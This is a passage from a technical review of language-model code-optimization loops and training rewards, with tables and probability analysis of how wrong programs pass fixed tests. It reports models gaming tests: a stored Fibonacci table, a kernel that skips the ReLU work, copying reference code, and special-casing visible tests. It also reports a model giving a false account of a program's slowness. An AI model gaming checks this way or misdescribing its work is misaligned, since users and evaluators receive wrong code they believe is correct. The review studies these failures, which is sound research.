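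Ou and colleagues added these features to CUDA-LLM, an existing search method. CUDA-LLM writes eight candidates, continues from the fastest correct one, and repeats this to a depth of eight. If all eight candidates fail, it repairs them in parallel until one works. The researchers tested it on KernelBench and on 68 C++ programs from PIE, the contest-program collection of Shypula and colleagues. For each method, the table gives the median across problems of the best speedup found.

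| Method | KernelBench level 1 | KernelBench level 2 | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 independent programs | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| CUDA-LLM | 2.49 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| CUDA-LLM with MaxCode | 3.17 | 1.61 | 1.74 |

Most of the gain over independent sampling on the kernels came from the existing search, while MaxCode's additions contributed more on PIE. The budget of 64 programs does not count the calls that write the diagnoses, so the full method used more computation than independent sampling. MaxCode made little difference to a two-step version of Huang and colleagues' loop, where the median stayed at 1.00 on both kernel levels and rose from 1.00 to 1.03 on PIE.

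Combining the diagnosis with the full history gave the highest median on KernelBench level 1 and on PIE. On level 2, it helped most to also highlight the best program. Adding only one of these features gave smaller gains and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

Running every candidate takes time, so Ou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to predict how fast a program the search would eventually reach from a given point. Good predictions would also distinguish between failing programs, which all get a reward of zero, even if one does nothing and another only needs a syntax error fixed. On a subset of the problems, using the predictions lowered the median speedup from 3.24 to 2.44 on KernelBench level 1 and raised it from 1.22 to 1.24 on level 2. On PIE, the median fell from 1.72 to 1.62, although the method ranked slightly better on average across problems. Ou and colleagues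 suggest that the training data may partly explain the mixed results, because it came from single chains of revisions, while the real search always continued from the best of several candidates.

### New examples at each step

*LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (Anupam, Shypula and Bastani, 2025) describes a system that matches programs by what they do, whereas SBLLM matches its stored edits by their code. At each step, a model describes the current program's algorithm in one sentence. The system retrieves the eight slow programs with the closest descriptions, along with their faster versions, and the model rewrites the current program once based on each pair. The fastest rewrite that passes the tests becomes the starting point for the next step, and the system tries 32 programs over four steps.

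The table gives the average speedup on 973 C++ programs from PIE. Every method had a budget of 32 programs.

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2.31 | 1.73 | 2.89 |
| Examples matched by code, one step | 4.43 | 4.23 | 7.03 |
| Examples matched by code, four steps | 5.84 | 4.93 | 7.62 |
| Examples matched by description, four steps | 8.03 | 8.70 | 9.18 |

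For comparison, the fastest versions by the original human programmers averaged a speedup of 3.63. Searching in four steps instead of one added between 0.6 and 1.4 to the speedup, and matching by description instead of by code added between 1.6 and 3.8. Anupam and colleagues call the two about equally important, but by these figures, matching by description helped more. Part of that advantage may come from more varied prompts, since the full method used eight different prompts per step with one example each, while the code-matching version put four examples into one prompt and sampled it eight times.

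Anupam and colleagues note that SBLLM reached only 1.55 on PIE's C++ programs with GPT-4. The gap is large, but the two groups used different models, and Gao and colleagues timed programs on a real machine instead of in the gem5 simulator.

The correctness check made surprisingly little difference to this search. When Anupam and colleagues selected the fastest GPT-4o programs without checking correctness, they chose an incorrect program in only 5 of 973 cases. SBLLM got much worse when it selected by speed alone, probably because the older ChatGPT made more mistakes, although that change also removed its filter for duplicates.

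To check correctness beyond the tests, Anupam and colleagues ran a model checker on 10 programs that DeepSeek 3.2 had optimized. A model checker searches for any input, within set limits, on which two programs differ. They found 8 of the optimized programs equivalent to the originals, and the other 2 differed only in minor ways such as extra line breaks. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and includes only programs the tool could handle.

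### Thousands of edits and one evaluator

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the best-known large-scale search of this kind. The user provides a problem specification, a working program to start from and an evaluator, code that scores each candidate. Google Cloud, which offers the system to customers, calls this a "ground truth" evaluator. Language models edit programs sampled from a database. The system then compiles, scores and ranks the edited programs and adds only the top-ranked correct ones to the database (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

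A database like this can fill up with near copies of one good program. AlphaEvolve counters this with techniques from evolutionary computing. An island model divides the candidates into groups that develop mostly separately, so one early success can't take over all of them. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each type, so a long program with an unusual idea can survive even if a short one is currently faster.

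Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel for its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for Transformer models, by up to 32.5%. According to course notes on coding agents from the University of Virginia, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers recovers about 0.7% of their computing capacity. These gains are much smaller than an eightfold speedup on contest programs, but the starting code was already highly optimized, and at Google's scale even 1% saves a great deal of computation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has since used AlphaEvolve's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure, so they have also had to work outside the evaluator.

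AlphaEvolve is only as reliable as its evaluator. The matrix-multiplication result came from a better way of dividing a large multiplication into smaller ones. This should not change the answer, so the evaluator mainly has to measure speed. When the models can rewrite the whole algorithm, they have many more ways to produce a wrong answer, and a search over thousands of candidates is more likely to find one that the evaluator misses.

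### Strict and relaxed acceptance rules

Every loop needs an acceptance rule, which determines whether a new candidate replaces or joins the programs already kept. The systems discussed so far differ in whether a slower program can replace a faster one.

| System | What the next round can build on | Can a slower program push out a faster one? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The latest revision that passes the visible tests | Yes |
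| Anupam and colleagues | The fastest passing program in the new batch, or the old one if none passes | Yes |
| *Afterburner* | The best-performing program | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Three programs, with the fastest correct ones first | No |
| Hajizadeh and Jana | A pool that retains earlier programs | No |

The first kind of rule can leave the user worse off than before. Emami and colleagues reran Huang and colleagues' loop with 11 models, each under four settings. In 10 of the 44 combinations, the final programs used more energy on average than the first ones. Emami and colleagues point out that the loop never checks energy before accepting a revision, and recommend adding such a check.

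A strict rule accepts a program only if it measures faster than the current best. *Improving Code Efficiency with Iterative Refinement using LLMs* reports that such rules are sensitive to timing noise and prone to overfitting the tests the loop has seen. Its system, ICER, uses a relaxed rule that prioritizes correctness and exploration, and the paper reports a better balance of accuracy and efficiency on unseen tests.

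If noise gives a program that normally takes 1.0 second a recorded time of 0.9 seconds, a strict rule will then reject a better program that takes 0.95 seconds.

Relaxing the rule may or may not reduce overfitting. Suppose the loop accepts the faulty binary search because the only visible test uses a sorted list. A strict rule, which accepts only faster programs, will then reject every correct linear search. A relaxed rule could let linear search back in, but it could just as easily replace a correct program with a false pass, because the visible test can't distinguish the two. ICER's better results on unseen tests may therefore come from its handling of noise or its emphasis on correctness, as well as from less overfitting. Separating these explanations would require applying both rules to the same candidates and comparing their false-pass rates.

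A loop can also use one rule to choose which program to modify next and another to choose its output. It can continue from a slower program while saving the fastest one found so far, so a failed experiment takes time but doesn't lose a good program. However, if the loop returns the fastest program that passed the visible tests, it can still return an incorrect program instead of a slower correct one.

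### When another round is worth running

Each round uses energy, and faster code may never save enough to make up for it. Emami and colleagues measured both sides for the five-round loop. If E is the energy used to write and revise the programs, n the number of problems with a valid solution, and ΔE the energy saved per run compared with a human solution, the cost is recovered after

N = E / (n × ΔE)

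runs of each program. With a reduced output limit, GLM-4.6V-Flash used 474,000 joules and solved about 90 problems, or roughly 5,300 joules per solution. Each run saved about 0.05 joules, so each program would have to run about 100,000 times.

This was the study's fastest recovery of the energy used for optimization. In 38 of the 44 combinations, the optimized code used 6% to 638% more energy than the human solutions, so no number of runs would recover the energy used for optimization. The human solutions were a demanding standard because they were top-rated answers from a programming forum. Three of the six combinations that saved energy solved fewer than 13% of the problems.

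The decision to run another round is better based on a comparison with the program the loop already has. Emami and colleagues cite earlier measurements made this way, where the break-even point ranged from under 100 runs to more than 220,000. The program that broke even soonest was very inefficient at first, and its energy use fell from 318 joules per run to 2.6. Later rounds are usually less worthwhile because they use about as much energy as the first ones and save less.

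A loop can't rely on the model to signal when the code is good enough. *Efficiency Hallucination* (Wilson, Kaiser and Musau, 2026) gave nine models highly rated human solutions to five programming problems and asked them to optimize the code for speed. All nine models changed all five solutions.

The models always changed something under the plain request, unsurprisingly, since it did not mention leaving the code alone. Wilson and colleagues then told them to suggest an edit only if they were more than 90% confident that it would make the code faster, and otherwise to say the code was already optimal. With this instruction, the models left the good solutions alone in 20 of 45 cases and still edited all 45 deliberately slowed versions. GPT-5.4 Mini left all five good solutions alone, the larger GPT-5.4 left one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash left none. Gemini 3.5 Flash once blamed the slowness on copying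 part of a list, which the program never did, and called its rewrite "extremely minimal and fast". With five problems per model, the differences between models are only suggestive. Wilson and colleagues also assumed that the human solutions were optimal and never timed the rewrites, so some of the edits may have made the code faster.

Measurements are a safer basis for stopping than the model's opinion. SBLLM, for example, ends its search when its selection stops changing. Timing can also filter out most rewrites that bring no gain. But until the search stops, each unnecessary rewrite adds to the risk of replacing a correct, fast program with one that got a lucky timing or passed the tests despite being wrong.

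## Training a model to refine its own code

In a loop that only prompts the model, the model loses what it learned from measuring one program when the next problem begins. Training uses the same measurements to change the model's weights, so they affect every program it writes afterwards. Weak tests can therefore do more harm in training, because a test that misses an error rewards the model for writing that kind of program instead of spoiling only one answer.

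### One round of Afterburner

*Afterburner* trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, to refine programs in a loop. In each round, the model receives the problem, the current program, and an instruction to save time, memory, or both. It also receives the program's running time, its peak memory, its memory use added up over the whole run, and whether it passed the tests. The model returns its reasoning and a new program. The prompt doesn't include the test inputs, so the model can't copy their answers.

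Monolith measures each program by running it in a fresh container with one processor core and 1 GB of memory. The problems come from Venus, a data set based on the programming site LeetCode. The researchers used 984 of its Python problems for reinforcement learning and kept 300 others for testing. Each problem has an average of about 107 human solutions for comparison. LeetCode does not publish its tests, so GPT-4o wrote a test generator for each problem. The researchers kept a generated input only if all the collected human solutions gave the same output. This guards against wrong expected outputs, but an input can pass the check and still be too easy to expose a faulty program.

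During reinforcement learning, each new program earns a reward with three parts:

R = 0.2 F + 0.5 C + 0.3 E

F is 1 if the answer has the required format and −1 if not. C depends on both the old program and the new one.

| Old program | New program | C |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1 |
| Passes | Passes | 0.5 |
| Fails | Fails | −0.5 |
| Passes | Fails | −1 |

E rewards efficiency. If the instruction is to save time, it is

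E = tanh[(old time − new time) / old time]

The tanh function keeps E between −1 and 1. If the new program fails a test, E is 0.

Suppose the old program passes the tests and takes 2 seconds. A new program that passes and also takes 2 seconds earns a reward of 0.45, and one that passes in 1 second earns 0.59. A program that fails earns −0.3 however fast it is. But an incorrect program that passes the tests in 1 second also earns 0.59, more than a correct program that still takes 2 seconds.

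### Why two methods level off

The researchers compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example answers, in this case the faster of two correct human programs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, here 16, and the above-average ones become more likely. The weight of answer i in the update is its advantage,

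A(i) = [R(i) − mean(R)] / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group.

The table shows results on the 300 test problems. The speed score is the average share of human solutions that the program matches or beats on running time.

| Training | Round 4: pass@1 | Round 4: speed score | Round 10: pass@1 | Round 10: speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.3% | 26.6 | 48.7% | 26.8 |
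| DPO | 51.7% | 28.5 | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 40.8 | 61.7% | 45.2 |

DPO's curve also levels off. *Afterburner* reports that GRPO's pass@1 rises from 47% to 62% over the rounds, and its speed score from 31% to 45%. If failed programs get a speed score of zero, GRPO's passing programs beat about 72% of human solutions at round 4 and 73% at round 10. Most of the gain in speed score after round 4 would then come from more programs passing the tests.

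The researchers argue that SFT learns surface patterns and soon runs out of places to apply them. DPO learns preferences from pairs collected in advance, so it is limited by the variety in those pairs. GRPO learns from measurements of the model's own programs. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which let it explore more. One experiment supports part of this account. Without the measurements in the prompt, the speed score at round 4 fell by 6.7 points for GRPO but only 1.2 for SFT and 1.1 for DPO.

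However, some of GRPO's advantage may come from the training that preceded it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Before GRPO, the model trained on 2,071 answers, with reasoning, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. That stage updated all the weights, while SFT and DPO trained only a small set of added ones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that exploration also made very slow programs more common. The share of answers slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% for the untrained model to 7.33% for the GRPO model. Some of the increase is because the trained model passes the tests far more often, but even among passing programs the share rose from about 1% to 12%.

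### Correctness first, speed second

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, trained a model to write fast code in a single attempt. They measured speed by counting processor instructions, because instruction counts vary less than running times. A program that fails a test scores 0. Among the passing answers to a problem, the slowest scores 1 and the fastest scores up to 2.

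The training has two stages. The first is DPO, in which 90% of the pairs contrast a correct program with an incorrect one, and 10% contrast a faster correct program with a slower one. The second is RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B on two benchmarks, where higher speed scores are better.

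| Training | EvalPerf: pass@1 | EvalPerf: speed score | Mercury: pass@1 | Mercury: speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 77.6 | 77.2% | 74.8 |
| DPO only | 81.6% | 88.5 | 84.4% | 76.7 |
| RLOO only | 82.5% | 82.0 | 89.9% | 76.0 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 84.3% | 88.8 | 90.8% | 79.0 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best from a highly correct starting model. The combination scored highest in every column, but its lead over RLOO alone in pass@1 was about two problems on each benchmark. On EvalPerf, nearly all the gain in speed came from DPO. When they ran GRPO from different starting models, the one without instruction training gave the fastest code on both benchmarks, but its pass@1 on EvalPerf was only 78.1%, compared with 84.3% when GRPO started from the DPO model. Starting from a more correct model therefore seems to help preserve correctness, but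 the evidence that it helps speed is weaker.

Training for speed alone can make a model's code less reliable, even when every training example is correct. DPO with only speed pairs, in which both programs had passed their tests, reached a pass@1 of 74.7% on EvalPerf. This was below the untrained model and below the 87.2% that DPO reached with only correctness pairs.

GRPO also lost correctness late in training, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose half the answers in a group earn 1.00 and half earn 1.01. Their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as in a group where half the answers fail with 0 and half pass with 1. A tiny difference in speed then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. The extended version, *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025), reports that rounding the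 rewards made GRPO's correctness much more stable. Rounding doesn't strengthen weak tests, so small speed differences probably contributed more to this decline than test overfitting did.

The training did produce false passes, though. In one case, the model answered a Fibonacci problem with a stored table of values up to the thirtieth. Feng and colleagues report that such tables passed the existing tests but failed on new inputs. A table lookup is also very fast, so it earned a higher reward than code that calculated the numbers.

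### Credit for an early attempt

When a model refines its code over several rounds, a bad program can be a useful step toward a good one. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, for this situation. They used GRPO on graphics-processor kernels from KernelBench, with four rounds per run. Each prompt contained the earlier kernels, short summaries of the reasoning behind them, and their error messages or speedups.

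A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scores 0. If training rewarded each round only for its own score, it would discourage slow first steps that lead to fast kernels. Giving every round the best score in the run would reward useless rounds as well. *LEAP* (2026), another project on kernels, criticizes the similar practice of spreading the final result over all rounds. Baronio and colleagues instead give round t the reward

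R(t) = s(t) + 0.4 s(t + 1) + 0.4² s(t + 2) + …

where s is the score of each round's kernel.

One of their example runs began with a speedup of 1.06, then a kernel that did not compile, then speedups of 0.61 and 1.19. The table shows what the rewards for those four rounds would be in training.

| Round | Speedup | Own score | Reward with later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
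| 2 | Did not compile | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The third kernel was slower than the original code, but it gets slightly more reward than the fourth because it came just before a success. The formula gives it this credit whether or not it contributed to that success.

Instead of summing the discounted scores, Baronio and colleagues also tried taking the largest, which is closer to how MaxCode values a search. The sum with a discount factor of 0.4 gave the best results over eight rounds, while the maximum with a factor of 0.8 did better over fewer rounds.

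To separate the effect of training from the effect of the loop, the experiment gave three models the same budget of 128 kernels per task and divided it in different ways. The table shows the speedup of each task's best kernel, averaged over all tasks, with tasks that had no correct kernel counted as 0.

| Training | 128 runs of 1 round | 32 runs of 4 rounds | 16 runs of 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
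| None | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Single attempts | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Runs of four rounds | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

All three models did better with more rounds, but the model trained on whole runs improved most. Without feedback, it did slightly worse than the single-attempt model. Both trained models found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks with 16 runs of 8 rounds, so the advantage of training on whole runs was in kernel speed. These results take the best of 16 runs. A single run of eight rounds produced a correct kernel 46% of the time, with a mean speedup of 0.40.

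Researchers disagree about partial credit for programs that fail. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels just for compiling or running, the model concentrated on those steps and neglected correctness. *RLPF* (2026), a training method for systems code, ranks failed programs by how far they get and correct ones by speed. With this reward, Qwen3-32B's share of correct, runnable solutions rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't settle whether partial credit helps in general.

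### Which tests decide the reward and the score

All four systems in the table train on one set of problems and report results on another. They differ in whether a loop uses the tests that determine the score.

| System | Tests for the reward | Tests for the loop | Tests for the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Afterburner* | Generated tests for the training problems | Generated tests for the new problem | No separate set described |
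| Feng and colleagues | Tests for the training problems | No loop | Tests from Mercury and EvalPerf |
| Baronio and colleagues | Random inputs for 180 training tasks | Random inputs for 100 new tasks | The same kind of check as in the loop |
| Chambon and colleagues | Tests for 1,000 training problems | No loop | Correctness tests for 302 other problems |

Evaluating a model on problems it wasn't trained on prevents it from scoring well by memorizing solutions during training. But the model can still learn a habit, such as storing answers in a table, that lets it pass the tests for new problems without properly solving them. This is more likely when the training and evaluation tests come from the same source. In Venus, GPT-4o wrote all the test generators, and they may miss the same kinds of cases.

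Afterburner's loop adds a second problem because, after a failure, the model gets a prompt that includes the failure and a request for a repair. If the same tests then decide the score, pass@1 after ten rounds measures how many problems the model can solve in about ten tries at those tests. Some of the rise from 47% to 62% could be false passes. More tries alone don't explain the rise, because the SFT model had just as many and barely improved. Afterburner could have measured the false-pass rate by testing the program kept at each round on fresh inputs, since the generators can produce new ones indefinitely.

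Random inputs give Kevin some protection against overfitting, since a kernel can't store answers for values that aren't known in advance. But the array sizes are fixed, and new values drawn in the same way may all fail to expose the same error. A shortcut like GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel could then pass in training, in the loop and in the final evaluation. Baronio and colleagues also had to block exploits such as copying the reference code.

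Chambon and colleagues measured the effect of stronger tests in the reward. They trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B for correctness alone, one with the original contest tests and one with generated tests added. They scored both on new problems with the larger set of tests. The added tests raised pass@1 from 43.5% to 46.7%, more than they would expect from variation between training runs. Two larger models gained 1.6 and 1.7 points. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, all three models lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points, so the benefit may be limited to problems similar to those used in training.

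Rewarding speed need not reduce correctness. In the same study, the most effective reward was given only if a program was both correct and fast enough compared with human solutions. With this reward, 31.3% of answers were correct and in the faster half of human solutions, up from 20.6% with training on the same tests without a speed reward. Pass@1 stayed almost the same, at 46.2% instead of 46.9%. Rewards that added separate amounts for correctness and speed lowered pass@1 to between 35.8% and 42.2%, because fast but wrong programs still received some reward. Afterburner also adds its rewards together, but avoids this problem by setting the efficiency part to 0 when a test fails.

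A loop can also keep its own tests separate from those used for scoring. In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received speedups measured on one set of workloads and was scored on another, without further training. Over three rounds, its successes rose from 4 to 10 of 25 tasks. The sample is small, but the gains carried over to workloads the loop had not used.

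## Why selecting on a fixed test set lets wrong programs through

The gains in *FrontierRefactor* carried over to new inputs, but nothing in a refinement loop guarantees this. A wrong program becomes the loop's output if it passes every visible test and runs faster than the other passing programs. Simple probability shows how often this can happen and how much of it depends on repetition. The error rates in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is cited.

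### Rare faults and few tests

Suppose a program gives a wrong output on a share ε of all possible inputs, and each test draws its input at random, independently of the others. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, so all n tests miss it with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The table applies this to 3 tests and to 96, roughly SBLLM's averages for visible and hidden tests.

| Share of inputs with a wrong output | Chance of passing 3 tests | Chance of passing 96 tests |
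|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 86% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 97% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 91% |

Three tests catch programs that fail on half of all inputs, but few that fail less often. Ninety-six tests catch nearly all programs that fail on 5% of inputs, but still miss many with rarer faults.

The escape rate, e, is the probability that an incorrect program passes all visible tests. For a model that makes many different mistakes, e is an average over its wrong programs. If half of them fail on 50% of inputs and half on 1%, e is 55% with 3 tests and 19% with 96. The formula applied to their average fault rate of 25.5% would instead give 41% and almost zero. The first few tests remove the badly broken programs but leave the ones with rare faults.

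Real tests are rarely random draws, which can make them better or worse than the formula suggests. Someone who deliberately tests an empty list can catch a fault that random inputs would almost never reveal. Tests that resemble each other, like the sorted lists that the faulty binary search passes, add little. Large test suites can have such gaps too. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a contest program that passed the benchmark's whole suite but failed on an input that a model had generated to tell candidate solutions apart.

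### The limit on resampling

The simplest way to use tests is to draw independent programs until one passes. Let p be the share of programs that are correct, and assume that correct programs always pass. Each attempt produces a correct passing program with probability p and a false pass with probability (1 − p)e. The false-pass rate is therefore

(1 − p)e / [p + (1 − p)e]

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. With p = 0.6 and e = 0.15, 60% of attempts are correct and 6% are false passes, so 9% of the passing programs are wrong, even after a thousand attempts.

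More attempts do make it likelier that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a correct program after N attempts as

S(N) = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

where s is the chance that an attempt passes and a is the chance that it passes and is correct. In the example, S is 60% after one attempt, 80% after two and 87% after three, but it can never exceed 91%.

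Results from repeated sampling can hide this limit. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the share of software issues a model solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests, so an incorrect fix that passed also counted.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and older models. Their visible tests were the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, and their hidden tests were the much larger suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Weaker models had higher false-pass rates. For some of them, a program that passed the visible tests was still less likely to be correct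 than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could make them as accurate as GPT-4o.

One false pass was a Code Llama 7B program that had to sort a list of number words such as "three" and "one". It went through the ten possible words in order and kept those that appeared in the list, so it dropped any repeats. The original tests did not catch this. Some false passes in the study had no logical error and failed the larger suites only because they ran too slowly on big inputs. The effect came mostly from programming problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit.

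Iyengar's HumanEval results seem to contradict this, but they measure a different rate. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests (the escape rate) rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o depends on the false-pass rate, which is the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the weaker model were right 10% of the time and the stronger one 87%, those escape rates would give false-pass rates of 12% and 4%. The stronger model makes far fewer errors, but they are harder to catch, probably because they affect fewer inputs. An escape rate measured with one model may therefore be much too low for a better one.

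### Why the false-pass rate can rise without feedback

The formula gives a constant false-pass rate for any one problem, but the rate is higher on harder problems. With e still at 15%, it is 1.6% on a problem the model gets right 90% of the time and 74% on one it gets right 5% of the time. The model usually passes the tests for easy problems on its first attempt, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones.

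Stroebl and colleagues found that the false-pass rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong, rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent. They model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. A wrong program has a 25% chance of passing the tests in both groups. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 16% are wrong, compared with 42% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% of those that first pass on the third. The overall false-pass rate rises from 16% after one attempt to 24% after three, and approaches 28% with more attempts.

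None of these attempts uses information from an earlier one, so a rising false-pass rate in a refinement loop doesn't by itself show that the feedback is the cause.

The rise still matters to anyone who uses the result. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts if a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct program does good. For all four models, it was five or fewer, even if computation was free. In program optimization, the user already has a slow, correct program, so stopping early may sacrifice only some speed.

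### Choosing the fastest program

So far, we have assumed that an optimization loop could return any program that passes the tests. It usually returns the fastest one, which makes a wrong output more likely if the wrong programs that pass tend to be faster than the correct ones.

They can be, because leaving out work saves time. The kernel that returned its input unchanged skipped the ReLU calculation, and the stored Fibonacci table skipped the arithmetic. In the most extreme case, every false pass is faster than every correct program, so a single false pass among the candidates is enough to win. With N candidates, the probability of this is

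1 − [1 − (1 − p)e]ᴺ

The table shows how often the returned program is wrong, again with p = 0.6 and e = 0.15. In the intermediate case, half of the false passes and 10% of the correct programs are unusually fast.

| Candidates | Speed unrelated to correctness | False passes often faster | False passes always faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 8 | 9% | 20% | 39% |
| 50 | 9% | 33% | 95% |

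The tests and the model stay the same throughout, so a larger search alone makes the result less reliable. This happens even without feedback between candidates, since fifty independent programs give the same 95% as fifty candidates from a search.

Iyengar proves that, in general, if a system always submits its highest-scoring candidate, its chance of being right approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. In the intermediate case, a third of the unusually fast programs are wrong, so the error rate levels off at 33%. With many candidates, the error rate therefore depends on how reliable the very fastest programs are, and the average passing program may be a poor guide to that.

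The top-ranked candidate can also be more reliable than the average one. If correct programs were always faster than false passes, selecting the fastest of eight would return a wrong one less than 0.1% of the time. Iyengar observed both effects when ranking answers by quality scores instead of speed. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for choosing at random among answers that language models had accepted. On a set of science questions, it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single model's check.

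For program speed, the extreme case is probably uncommon, since the search by Anupam and colleagues rarely returned a wrong program even without a correctness check. But the risk can differ greatly between tasks. A contest problem may offer few ways to skip work without failing a test, but when a kernel's tests use only positive inputs, an obvious shortcut is to leave out the handling of negative ones.

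### Lucky timings

Selecting the fastest program also exaggerates its speed. Suppose 50 programs all take 1 second, but each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5%. The lowest of the 50 measurements will on average be about 0.89 seconds, which is 2.25 standard deviations below the true time. The selected program therefore looks about 11% faster than it is, which is enough to count as optimized under the usual 10% rule. With 8 programs, the false gain is about 7%.

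Averaging 25 runs of each program would cut the noise to 1% and the false gain to about 2%, provided the errors in different runs are independent. They may not be, because a computer that is busy for several minutes can slow all 25 runs together. Timing the winner again and reporting only the new time removes the selection bias, because the new run is no more likely to be lucky than any other. Real noise can be much worse than in this example, as Shypula and colleagues found when they timed identical programs.

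If the loop starts from a correct reference program, timing noise can also cause the loop to replace that program with a rewrite that is no faster. In the running example, that rewrite has a 9% chance of being a false pass.

### Revisions that have seen the failing tests

Unlike independent attempts, revisions can adapt to the tests. After a failure, many loops show the model the input, the expected output and what the program returned. The model may then fix the underlying error, or it may add a special case for that input. If it adds one for every visible test, the program becomes a lookup table that passes them all, however many there are. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ then no longer applies, because it assumes that the program was written without knowledge of the tests.

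Suppose again that 60% of first attempts are correct, 6% are false passes and 34% fail. The loop sends the failures back to the model, which correctly repairs half of them and patches another fifth so that they work only on the visible tests. This brings the totals to 77% correct and 12.8% false passes, so the share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 9% to 14%. Fresh attempts at the failed problems would have left that share at 9%, assuming all the problems are equally hard.

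In this example, feedback raises the false-pass rate if more than 9% of the newly passing revisions are patches rather than real repairs, and lowers it if fewer are. The calculation can't show whether iteration causes overfitting, because that depends on how often models patch and how often they repair.

A loop that returns only running times gives the model less information for fitting its code to the tests. However, the loop still uses the test results to decide which programs to keep, and later revisions build on those programs, so they depend on the tests indirectly. Statisticians study this kind of dependence in adaptive data analysis, where the result of one analysis determines the next analysis of the same data.

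### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the danger in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each example 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They split the examples into a training set and a holdout set, which researchers keep aside to check results, and selected attributes whose correlation with the labels was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set because they had used that same set to select the attributes.

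Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each check reveals. It compares a measurement on the training set with the same measurement on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout data. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold for what counts as close. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results. In the experiment, this prevented the overfitting. Thresholdout can support a very large number of checks as long as few of them reveal a discrepancy.

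A related argument by Dwork and colleagues needs no noise and applies directly to yes-or-no test results. If a search receives b bits of feedback from the tests, it can end in at most 2ᵇ different ways. Each possible final program is then independent of the tests, so the chance that the search returns a program that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs and still passes is at most

2ᵇ × (1 − ε)ⁿ

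If ε = 5% and the acceptable risk is 5%, one program written in advance needs 59 random tests, while a search that receives one bit of feedback in each of ten rounds needs 194. If the model sees the tests themselves, b is so large that the bound is useless.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar limit for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Teams therefore learn little from random fluctuations. ICER's relaxed rule handles noise the opposite way, by making it easier for a candidate to survive.

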